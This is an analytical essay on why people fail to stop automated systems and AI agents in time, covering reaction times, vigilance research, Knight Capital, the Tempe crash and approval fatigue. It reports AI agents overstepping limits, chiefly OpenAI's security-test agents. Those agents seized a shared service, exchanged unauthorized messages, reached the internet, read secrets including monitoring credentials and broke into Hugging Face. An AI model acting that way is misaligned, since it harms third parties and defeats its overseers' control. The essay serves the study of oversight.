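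An operator could make a mistake by stopping an agent halfway through moving records between two databases. A company that tests its operators' speed by timing their responses to routine alerts may conclude that they are slower than they would be in an emergency, because nobody was hurrying during the test.

### Why the average is a poor guide

Suppose an agent does serious harm 10 seconds after an alarm. One operator always takes 6 seconds to stop it. A second operator takes 2 seconds on 95 of every 100 alarms, but 60 seconds on the other five because he has left his desk. The second operator has a faster average, 4.9 seconds, but with 200 such alarms a year he would be too late about ten times, while the first operator would always act in time.

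Zhang and colleagues make this point about cars, where crashes depend on the unusually slow responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, likewise warn that individual drivers may have taken much longer than the averages. The averages are still informative, because conditions with slow averages also tended to have widely varying times (the correlation was 0.82). But Zhang and colleagues say their results can't be used to decide how much time would be safe.

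The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. If 19 drivers respond in 3 seconds and one does nothing, the average is still 3 seconds, although 5 percent of the drivers failed to take over. If someone supervising an agent similarly fails to respond, the harm continues.

People in these experiments also had advantages over someone supervising agents. They sat at the controls of one vehicle, usually with an alarm that signaled when to act. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, which gave many of them practice, whereas an operator responsible for forty agents may not have had an alert for weeks.

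Nearly all the studies used driving simulators, which may have had the opposite effect, because a driver who knows that a crash can't hurt him may feel less need to hurry. Still, the operator of forty agents would probably take longer than the average of 2.72 seconds.

In the 2.72 seconds the average driver took to touch a control, an agent deleting 3 records a second would still remove about 8, compared with 255 during the operator's 85 seconds in the first invented example. An agent deleting 1,000 a second would remove 2,720 in the same 2.72 seconds.

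### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, an American brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, began trading by mistake. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop it. The program was an ordinary router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

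The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. When Power Peg was in use, a counter stopped it once it had traded enough shares to complete a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

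At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30, when trading began, a group of employees had received 97 of them, roughly one every 55 seconds. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't review them when they arrived. The firm therefore had 89 minutes to find the fault before it lost any money.

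After the market opened, seven servers handled the orders correctly. The eighth kept sending orders to the exchanges, regardless of how many shares it had already bought or sold. While processing 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

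Senior employees noticed something wrong at the opening, when they saw a large volume of trades building up in one of the firm's accounts. But their monitoring tool gave no automatic warning and didn't display the account's limit, so users had to remember it. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collected trades from several sources, so the employees couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

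Knight's technicians then tried to find the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so orders now activated it there too. The SEC found that Knight had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The average loss was

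$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million per minute,

or about $170,000 a second. This is only an average, since the final loss depended on share prices and the technicians' mistake made the router worse partway through. At that rate, a stop after five minutes would have cost about $51 million and saved some $409 million. Someone who reacted as fast as the average driver would have lost less than half a million.

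Whether a person could have stopped the router in time depends on how much loss counts as serious. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the trades collected. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares bought and those sold. If they had built up in that account at a steady rate, it would have passed its limit in 0.8 seconds, before almost anyone could have reacted. But Knight would have taken nearly ten minutes to lose its first $100 million, so a person could have prevented most of the loss.

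Samuel's account of machines fits the case well. The router had no will, and people had written every instruction it followed. Wiener's warning fits too, because the router kept trading while Knight's employees looked for the information they needed. But Wiener's advice to give the machine the right purpose would not have prevented the loss, which came from old code and a missed server. Knight wanted the router to fill its customers' orders and had given it no other purpose.

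The SEC thought that a simple second check of the servers, or monitoring the e-mails, could have prevented the incident. Either would have helped before the router's speed mattered. The regulator also criticized Knight for not comparing the orders leaving its router with those entering it. With 212 orders going in and millions coming out, a comparison could have revealed the fault very early. One of Knight's trading groups already had controls that automatically shut down some strategies when they passed a set limit. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings.

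### Too fast to stop, or slow and unnoticed

The available timings for AI agents are rougher than Knight's, but they differ by even more. The table includes Knight for comparison.

| Incident | Time to harm | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI researcher's agent gives away the contents of his cryptocurrency wallet, by his account | As long as one transfer, if it was a single one | Nobody stopped it in time |
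| Yue's agent clears her inbox, February 2026 | Moments if the messages were gone for good, much longer if she could restore them | More than two minutes |
| Knight's router trades by mistake, August 2012 | Under a second to pass the account's limit, nearly ten minutes to lose $100 million | About 45 minutes |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | Not known | Several days |

The wallet and the attack on Hugging Face need different remedies. The transfer from the wallet was a single, irreversible action that a faster supervisor couldn't have stopped, so the wallet needed a limit set beforehand.

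The attack on Hugging Face involved roughly 17,600 logged actions over three days, which would be one every 15 seconds if they were evenly spread. At that rate, an operator who took 85 seconds to respond to an alert would have let about six more actions through. Responding faster would have prevented very few actions compared with noticing the attack a day earlier.

Every agent has a shortest time in which a person could stop it, assuming an alert goes off immediately and she is already at the controls. She can't prevent harm that comes sooner than that, however attentive she is. If the harm comes later and she still doesn't stop the agent in time, the delay must have come from something else, such as a late alert or her being away from the controls. An owner can estimate this shortest time with drills, though operators who expect a drill will look faster than they are. To find out whether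 they would usually be in time, the owner should also run unannounced drills and look at the slowest responses.

Many harms accumulate slowly from individual acts that each take effect immediately. If an agent sends one patient's record to the wrong address every hour, anyone has time to stop it, but each disclosure is complete as soon as the message arrives. A supervisor who catches the error after three days can protect the patients whose records haven't been sent yet, but she is too late to prevent the first 72 disclosures.

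Wiener also gave an example of harm that is slow throughout. A factory that runs for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by filling his warehouses with bottles nobody will buy before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have walked to the switch on any day in those six months, but he had no reason to because each day's production looked like success.

An AI agent could do the same with refunds. Suppose it pays 100 refunds a day and overpays two of them by $40 each. The company loses $80 a day, which is hard to see in the accounts, but the loss reaches $14,400 after 180 days. No alarm goes off, and stopping the agent in two seconds instead of two hours would save less than $10.

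Regular checks would help much more. If an employee examines 20 randomly chosen refunds a day and recognizes every overpayment she sees, she has about a 33 percent chance of finding one on the first day (1 − 0.98²⁰) and about a 98 percent chance within ten days. By then the company has lost at most $800. These odds hold only if she reads the two-hundredth refund as carefully as the first, after nine days in which she may have found nothing wrong.

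## Whether people can keep watching

An employee who has checked 200 refunds and found nothing wrong will probably read the next 20 less carefully. Psychologists have studied this kind of lapse since the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out how well people keep watch over long periods.

### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth built a simple stand-in for a radar screen and published his first results in 1948. British servicemen watched a hand move around a clock-like dial in single steps and had to report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent within half an hour and kept falling, more slowly, for the rest of the two-hour watch. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

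*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, compares results from three laboratories that each used about 30 signals an hour. In one, people detected about 85 percent of the signals at the start and 75 percent at the end. In the other two, detection fell from around 70 percent to just above 50, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

Mackworth could reduce or prevent the decline by interrupting the watch with a phone call, giving people a half-hour break or telling them how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive made no difference, so reminding operators to concentrate after they miss a problem probably helps very little.

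A watcher may miss more signals because she has become worse at telling them from everything else, because she wants stronger evidence before she reports one, or because she has stopped looking. Researchers try to separate these causes by also counting false alarms. They measure how well she can tell signals from other events as

d′ = z(share of signals detected) − z(share of other events reported by mistake),

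where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she starts by detecting 80 percent of signals and raising a false alarm on 5 percent of other events, so d′ is about 2.5. If she later detects 60 percent and her false alarms drop to 1.3 percent, d′ is still about 2.5, and she has only become more reluctant to report. If her false alarms stay at 5 percent, d′ falls to 1.9, and she really has become worse at telling the two apart.

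Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether watchers detect fewer signals over time because they become more reluctant to report them or because they become worse at telling them from other events, which lowers d′. Some concluded that reluctance explains most of the decline when events come slowly, and that d′ also falls when events come fast. Others have recently challenged the claim about fast events. A watcher who looks away for a while makes no reports, true or false, during that time, so her results can look like a mixture of reluctance and lower d′.

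Rare signals are harder to catch from the start. In 1969 the psychologists Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to detect rows in which one disk was slightly larger. The share of such rows ranged from 2 to 36 percent. When targets were rarer, people detected a smaller share of them and also raised fewer false alarms. Someone who almost never sees a real signal has good reason to doubt the next one, and demanding more evidence is sensible if a false alarm does as much harm as a miss. With agents, a miss is often much more harmful, since an unnecessary stop may waste ten minutes while failing to stop the agent may result in the loss of a database.

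These experiments resemble agent supervision only in part. Mackworth's double step lasted only a moment, while an agent's log stays on the screen, and a supervisor who understands the work may find it more interesting than a dial. But most agents also cause problems far less often than 30 times an hour, the rate of signals in the experiments. The experiments are good evidence that attention declines, but much weaker evidence of how quickly it would decline in someone watching an agent.

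### Ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the task they do worst. Designers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, and then ask people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Operators also get less practice at the job itself, so their skills may have declined by the time they need them in an emergency.

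Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) apply her argument to AI agents in *Looks Fine to Me*. One of the 12 regular AI users they interviewed said their coding skills were getting rusty because they generated everything with AI. Another had checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

Psychologists commonly define automation complacency as paying too little attention to an automated system, typically because the system seldom fails. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of the research supports this definition. Researchers have found automation complacency in air traffic control and in simulated industrial plants. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that fail less often.

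A reliable agent can be safer than an unreliable one even if its supervisor becomes complacent. Suppose one agent makes 10 serious mistakes in 1,000 tasks and its supervisor catches 80 percent of them, so 2 get through. A better agent makes only 1, and its complacent supervisor catches 20 percent, so on average 0.8 get through. The better agent is still safer, but nearly all of that safety comes from its own reliability. An owner who counts on the supervisor to catch 80 percent of its mistakes overestimates his protection.

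### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's automated system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

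| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 s | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | The system first detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 s | The system recognizes an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 s | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes the steering wheel |

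The system kept changing its classification of the pedestrian and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had added a one-second delay so that the car would not brake violently at false alarms, and the system did not warn the operator when the delay began. Uber was relying on the operator to see the danger herself.

Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She had put it at the bottom of the centre console, and she spent 34 percent of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down there, once for 26.5 seconds. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The average take-over time in the driving experiments, 2.72 seconds, falls within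 that range, so an attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or at least reduced the speed of impact.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system took control. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the others. (Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result, but a British research centre's track test also found that a standard car would stop or slow significantly.)

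The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for doing too little about complacency, which it considers a predictable result of asking someone to monitor automation. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew from two operators to one. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, even though occasional checks had already caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules.

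### Approving an agent's requests

Users of Claude Code have a different task, because the agent stops and asks before it runs a command. They may get hundreds of these requests in a day. People then stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that the figure had reached 97 percent.

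Careful and careless reviewers can have the same high approval rate, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests should be refused. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97 percent. A reviewer who refuses 30 at random also approves 97 percent, but catches only about one of the 30 that should be refused.

Users also reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read the requests that seem worth reading. But someone may reject a plan only because they would do the job differently.

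Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew it was a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused. About 17 percent refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5 percent refused when it came after 50 or more other requests.

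This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, because the researchers knew which request deserved a refusal. But the testers worked in an environment made for the study, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of theirs, and people may be more careful with their own files. Even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half. Anthropic was also arguing for a new default setting, in which a program checks the agent's actions and people are asked to approve far fewer of them. In the same experiment, that program blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands.

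Many users have stopped checking each command. Anthropic reports that 62 percent have either used a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on the computer.

### Looking for faults in finished work

Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people evaluate an agent's work after it has finished. They gave each of 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail and a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but still passed the checks. The instructions warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

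Participants fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39 percent). In 79 percent of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The success rate was 17 percent among the six beginners and 57 percent among the seven advanced programmers, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Programming skill therefore seems to have helped more than familiarity with the tool, although both groups of programmers were very small.

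People who caught the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. They also spent a larger share of the task without typing, 62 percent compared with 43, perhaps because they were reading. An employer who measured oversight by clicks and keystrokes could easily mistake careful reviewers for lazy ones.

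Outside the laboratory, people also fail to look past a passed test. Dhanorkar (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that some developers treat test results as guarantees that an agent's code is correct, partly because the code is hard to review.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had people supervise agents while they operated websites containing dark patterns, designs that steer visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the dark patterns when supervising. They often avoided them by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, so some of these stops may have been unnecessary. Their attention also narrowed to the path the agent had chosen. Eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and the live screen, and often missed actions because the screen changed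 too fast.

Human supervision can still help despite these results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several studies in which agents performed better when people could step in than when the agents worked alone. But those studies measured how well the job got done, and a person can improve the average result while missing most of the rare disasters.

### How waiting alerts add up

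In all these experiments, each person dealt with one agent. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four sessions open and checks on them when he needs to. Someone with forty agents can't do that, so she relies on alerts, and each alert goes unanswered until she gets to it.

Suppose a reviewer takes five minutes over an average alert and can therefore clear 12 an hour. Call the arrival rate λ alerts an hour, and let W be the average time in hours from an alert's arrival until she has finished with it. A new alert finds λW others in front of it on average, including the one she is working on. She has to deal with all of those and then with the new one, at a twelfth of an hour each, so

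W = (λW + 1) ÷ 12, which gives W = 1 ÷ (12 − λ).

| Alerts per hour | Share of her time spent on alerts | Average time per alert, including waiting | Alerts that take longer than 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 5% |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 37% |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 61% |

Going from 10 alerts an hour to 11 doubles the average delay, even though the reviewer is still idle for about five minutes an hour. Her manager could conclude from her timesheet that she can take on more agents. At 12 alerts an hour, the queue would grow without limit.

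If an agent keeps working until someone reviews its alert, the wait adds to the time it takes to stop the agent. At 3 deletions a second, the agent deletes 1,800 items during a 10-minute wait and 10,800 during an hour. If the agent pauses when the alert goes off, the wait only delays its work.

The calculation assumes that alerts arrive independently and at random, that review times vary randomly around five minutes (many short, a few very long), and that one person takes the alerts in order under a steady load. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average at 11 alerts an hour would be about 33 minutes instead of 60. Bursts of alerts make the delays longer. If one faulty update sets off alerts from all forty agents at once, the reviewer needs 200 minutes to review them. A real reviewer would probably hurry, which shortens the queue but makes her more likely to dismiss the alert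 that mattered.

### Rotation and a second person

The simplest remedy is to let people rest. A half-hour break helped Mackworth's participants, and in a 1958 experiment, interruptions of 30 seconds every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. An employer could therefore try short pauses before paying for twice as many operators. Handing over to someone else also has a drawback, because the new person doesn't know what the agents were doing or what the owner asked for.

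Rotation addresses tiredness from a long watch, which wasn't the main problem in Tempe. Video shows the operator apparently handling something in the console before the car left Uber's premises. After the crash, Uber limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. It also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that raises an alert when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. The camera would have detected an operator watching television, but like the vigilance devices on trains, it can't show that the operator is taking in what is happening.

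A second reviewer also shortens the queue. If two people share the 11 alerts an hour, the average time per alert falls from 60 minutes to a little over 6, because both are seldom busy at once. Each would be idle more than half the time, so the cost of a second reviewer may be hard to justify.

### Fewer and better alerts

Removing unnecessary alerts shortens the queue and may also make people better at judging the rest. Suppose a user gets 200 permission requests a day, of which 4 deserve a refusal. If a program clears 180 routine ones, the user can spend ten times as long on each of the remaining 20, and the share that deserves a refusal rises from 2 percent to 20 percent. In Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiment, people detected a larger share of the targets when targets were more common. The effect may be smaller for commands than for the disks used in that experiment, but it should work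 in the same direction.

Anthropic's new default goes further, since the program approves or blocks most actions itself. It resumes prompting the user only after it has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. People then have very little to review, but they never see the dangerous actions it allows. Filtering therefore helps only if the program rarely allows something a person would have refused.

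Asking users important questions at the planning stage might also help. Users who approve nearly every command still reject more than a third of plans, so a harness could put those questions in the plan and then enforce the answers. The manager, for example, could approve her list of 4,000 customers once.

### Planted tests

Airports test luggage screeners by occasionally inserting a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag, and afterwards tell them it was a test. The owner of an agent could do the same with harmless imitations of dangerous requests, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

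Tests like these make targets less rare and give people feedback, one of the few things that helped Mackworth's watchers. They also measure the share of known problems that a person catches, which approval rates and interruption rates can't. But an owner who runs one test each working day would need about five months to collect 100, and if the reviewer caught 80 of them, her true rate could still be anywhere from about 72 to 88 percent.

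How long a test keeps someone alert is uncertain. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants caught half of the silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure (12 of 24). When one correct task came between the failure and the defect, they caught 1 of 11. If that drop is real, a weekly test would do little to keep people alert. But the second figure comes from six people, and overall, participants did about equally well before and after the visible failure.

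Tests can also backfire. A reviewer who learns what the tests look like may watch only for those, and one who gets too many may mistake a real emergency for another test. The tests need to vary, and the reviewer should learn that a request was a test only after she has answered it.

### Machine summaries

A summary can save time by replacing pages of logs with a few lines. If it cuts the average review from five minutes to four, the reviewer can clear 15 alerts an hour instead of 12. When alerts arrive at 11 an hour, that reduces the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review from 60 minutes to 15.

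But summaries are automated too, and people can become complacent about them. If a summary is right 99 times in 100, reviewers will probably stop opening the logs. In the programming study, the passed checks worked like a one-word summary, and most participants who trusted them confidently handed over faulty code.

A useful summary would therefore point the reviewer to evidence she can check quickly, such as the number of records deleted next to the number she asked to have deleted. It should also come from something other than the agent. Yue's agent had lost her instruction to wait, so its own summary might well have reported good progress with the inbox. A separate program with access to that instruction could have listed every deletion as unapproved.

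## Whether the person who is alerted orders the stop

Even after a prompt alert with a clear summary, someone must still decide whether to halt the agent. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about agents in a security test. Responders correctly traced the activity to that test, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. Two weeks later, agents in OpenAI's security tests broke into Hugging Face.

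### OpenAI's chances to stop

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in a closed environment with some of its usual safeguards switched off, to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which was responsible for much of the activity. OpenAI's August technical report lists what its staff saw and did before and after the break-in.

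| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access | Similar activity continues in June |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required |
| 5 July | A shared software service has failed, and responders find that agents had taken control of it | Staff take the service offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
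| 7 July | A rebuilt service is running with new protections | Security tests resume |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken into its systems | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert goes off at 12:03 UTC | Responders begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and blocks the test from running |

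The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI didn't notice it. Perez notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped it without knowing who was behind it.

On 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI that the company had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time" (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). The complaint was fair about the break-in, but the August report showed that people at OpenAI had seen similar behaviour more than six weeks earlier.

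The decision on 27 June is the hardest to judge. An alarm about hacking is ambiguous during a test of hacking, and once responders had traced the activity to ExploitGym, they had an innocent-looking explanation. But that didn't establish that the agents were staying within the test's limits, and the responders had also found the agents exchanging messages through a service meant for something else. OpenAI reports the on-call staff's advice but not their reasons, which may have been better than the outcome suggests.

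Staff responded to the broken service the same day, 5 July. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC and had a rebuilt service running less than five and a half hours later. But their response dealt mainly with the service, and the agents returned to work on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message exchange at that time, or how much it mattered. Yet responders had identified it eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. Whoever decides to restart an agent is also judging whether it is safe to run, so that person needs to know what earlier responders found.

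On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first order to stop a run. During that time, at 14:43, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. If staff had paused the runs within half an hour of the alert, the pause would have come more than two hours before the agents read these secrets.

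### What an earlier alert would have changed

The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, or by early on 10 July.

This is the company's own estimate, and it concerns an incident its engineers had already studied when they revised the monitoring. It doesn't show how well the system would catch a kind of trouble they hadn't seen before. The estimate also comes without a false-alarm rate, which matters because a team that gets one page a month will probably take each page more seriously than a team that gets ten a night.

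Even if the estimate is right, an earlier alert might not have been enough. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and nobody ordered a stop. OpenAI's new rule on responding to alerts therefore matters at least as much as the new monitoring. Under that rule, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

The rule might still have failed on 27 June. The alert was genuine, so someone who read the rule strictly would have paused the run. But someone who considered hacking normal in a hacking test could have called the alert a false alarm and let the run continue without breaking the rule. Staff need to know beforehand which behaviour is forbidden even in such a test.

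OpenAI says it is drawing up such a list, with a required response for each level of severity. Unauthorized coordination between agents will be on it, so what the internal team saw in late May would have required escalation. The company also plans to specify who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. It is building tools to let responders halt every run of a given test or type of agent at once.

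### How sure a responder needs to be

A simple calculation shows why a responder should often halt an agent that is probably harmless. Suppose that halting a harmless agent wastes an amount C, and that leaving a harmful one running loses an amount L. If the responder thinks the agent is harmful with probability p, halting it wastes (1 − p)C on average, while letting it continue loses pL. Halting is better when

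pL > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + L).

In an invented example, restarting a test costs $20,000 and a break-in costs $2 million. Stopping the test is better if the chance of a break-in is above about 1 percent, so the responder should stop it even if she is 98 percent sure nothing is wrong. If she can pause the agent and resume it later for $1,000, the threshold drops to about 0.05 percent.

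The person on call may weigh false and missed stops quite differently from her employer. She may have to explain a false stop to annoyed colleagues, whereas much of the harm from a missed one falls on the company or on strangers. Someone who dreads a false stop as much as a missed one will wait until harm is more likely than not. An employer can counter this by promising not to punish reasonable false stops, or by adopting a rule like OpenAI's, which requires her to justify letting the agent continue.

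The formula leaves out the option of investigating before pausing the agent. That may be sensible for a slow agent, but suppose a harmful agent does $10,000 of damage a minute. A 30-minute investigation with the agent still running loses $300,000 if the alert is genuine, while pausing first wastes $1,000 if the alert is false. In that case, the responder should pause the agent and investigate afterwards.

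The person who is alerted doesn't know p or L precisely. The calculation is more useful when a company writes its rules, because the company can estimate what a pause costs and work out roughly how much suspicion should justify one.

### People who could see the danger

No rider pressed the stop button in the Massachusetts escalator accident, and uncertainty can't explain why, since the people passing through Davis station that morning could see that a man was trapped. According to news reports that Perez cites, riders walked past on the adjacent staircase, and two briefly pulled at the man, Steven McCluskey, before moving on. The first call for help came after about twenty minutes.

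People aren't usually so passive. Perez cites a study of security-camera footage from several countries, in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. At Davis, the two riders who pulled at McCluskey were willing to act, but they didn't press the button. They may not have noticed it or realized they were allowed to use it.

After his death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The campaign may have helped, but so may the news coverage of the first accident, and two accidents are too few to separate their effects.

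Advertising a stop button can also invite misuse. Washington's transit authority at first avoided drawing attention to its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. In London, anyone who sets off an emergency system without reasonable cause can be fined. This discourages misuse while letting the operator keep the button available to everyone.

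Airline pilots know where their controls are, and they still often fail to break off a landing when they should. If the final approach is unstable, the rules require the pilot to abandon the landing, go around and try again. Pilots do this in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project that Perez cites. Most of those who continue presumably land safely, which would make it easier to continue the next time.

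This suggests a risk for OpenAI, whose staff are only "expected" to pause when in doubt. A responder who has let ten odd-looking tests continue without harm may do the same with the eleventh, whatever the rule requires. The aviation industry has added automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. A company running agents could go further and make the pause automatic, so that it lasts until a person ends it.

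### Perez's four elements of a stop

Perez identifies four conditions for a stop: the means to stop a system (technical affordances), the authority to use those means (interruption authority), the evidence that justifies a stop (epistemic triggers), and the people whose knowledge counts (epistemic standing). Applying these conditions to the escalator and to the alert of 27 June shows how differently two failures can arise.

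| Element | The escalator | OpenAI's test on 27 June |
|---|---|---|
| Technical means | A marked button that works at once | Staff could stop a run, as they later did |
| Authority | Anyone present | On-call staff gave advice, and OpenAI has since promised to clarify who decides |
| Evidence | An accident in plain sight | Real but ambiguous activity, and no finished list of behaviour that called for a stop |
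| Whose knowledge counts | Any rider's | Divided among responders, the team that had seen similar behaviour in May, and leaders |

All four elements were in place at Davis station, so they are not enough by themselves. OpenAI had the means, but the other three elements were unsettled. A company can settle those before the next alert.

The person who notices a danger often lacks the authority to order a stop. In American chemical plants, federal rules assign emergency shutdowns to qualified operators, while the worker who first sees the danger may have only the right to refuse to work. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one.

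For AI agents, an employer could go further and let any employee pause a run, but let only a few people who have read the earlier reports restart it. The internal team that saw the message exchange in May could then have halted the agent without first persuading the security staff. But pausing would have to cause little disruption, and the employer would need to deal with people who paused agents carelessly.

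### What stopped 1,213 harmful systems

Perez's incident study gives some idea of how often each kind of stop occurs. He drew on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, which held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to May 2026. He used 80 to develop his coding rules. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then each coded the remaining 1,400 without seeing the other's answers.

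The coding removed 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part. Perez resolved disagreements between the models by rules he had fixed in advance, but decided contested cases himself when they involved autonomous systems or physical harm.

| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company or other private body withdrew the system | 76 |
| A government agency or executive ordered a stop | 58 |
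| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut the system off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff in the system worked | 32 |
| Nobody stopped it, although a stop was available | 340 |
| Nobody stopped it, because the technical means or the legal authority was missing | 632 |

A built-in cutoff, which is what most people mean by a kill switch, worked in fewer than 3 percent of the incidents. Institutions brought about most of the stops, which supports Perez's argument that stopping depends on more than a device.

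The stops counted in these figures didn't always prevent the harm. The figures include Uber's suspension of its road tests after a pedestrian's death in Tempe. However, they don't include a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one hitting a small child. Somebody stopped 20 percent of the systems, but the share stopped in time is probably well below that.

In the 632 incidents where something was missing, the gap depended on the type of harm.

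| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing | Share legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Perez's example of a legal gap is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. For years, researchers and defendants challenged its accuracy and its treatment of Black defendants, but no institution with the power to suspend it did so. His examples of technical gaps include the robot in the mall, which could not detect the danger in time.

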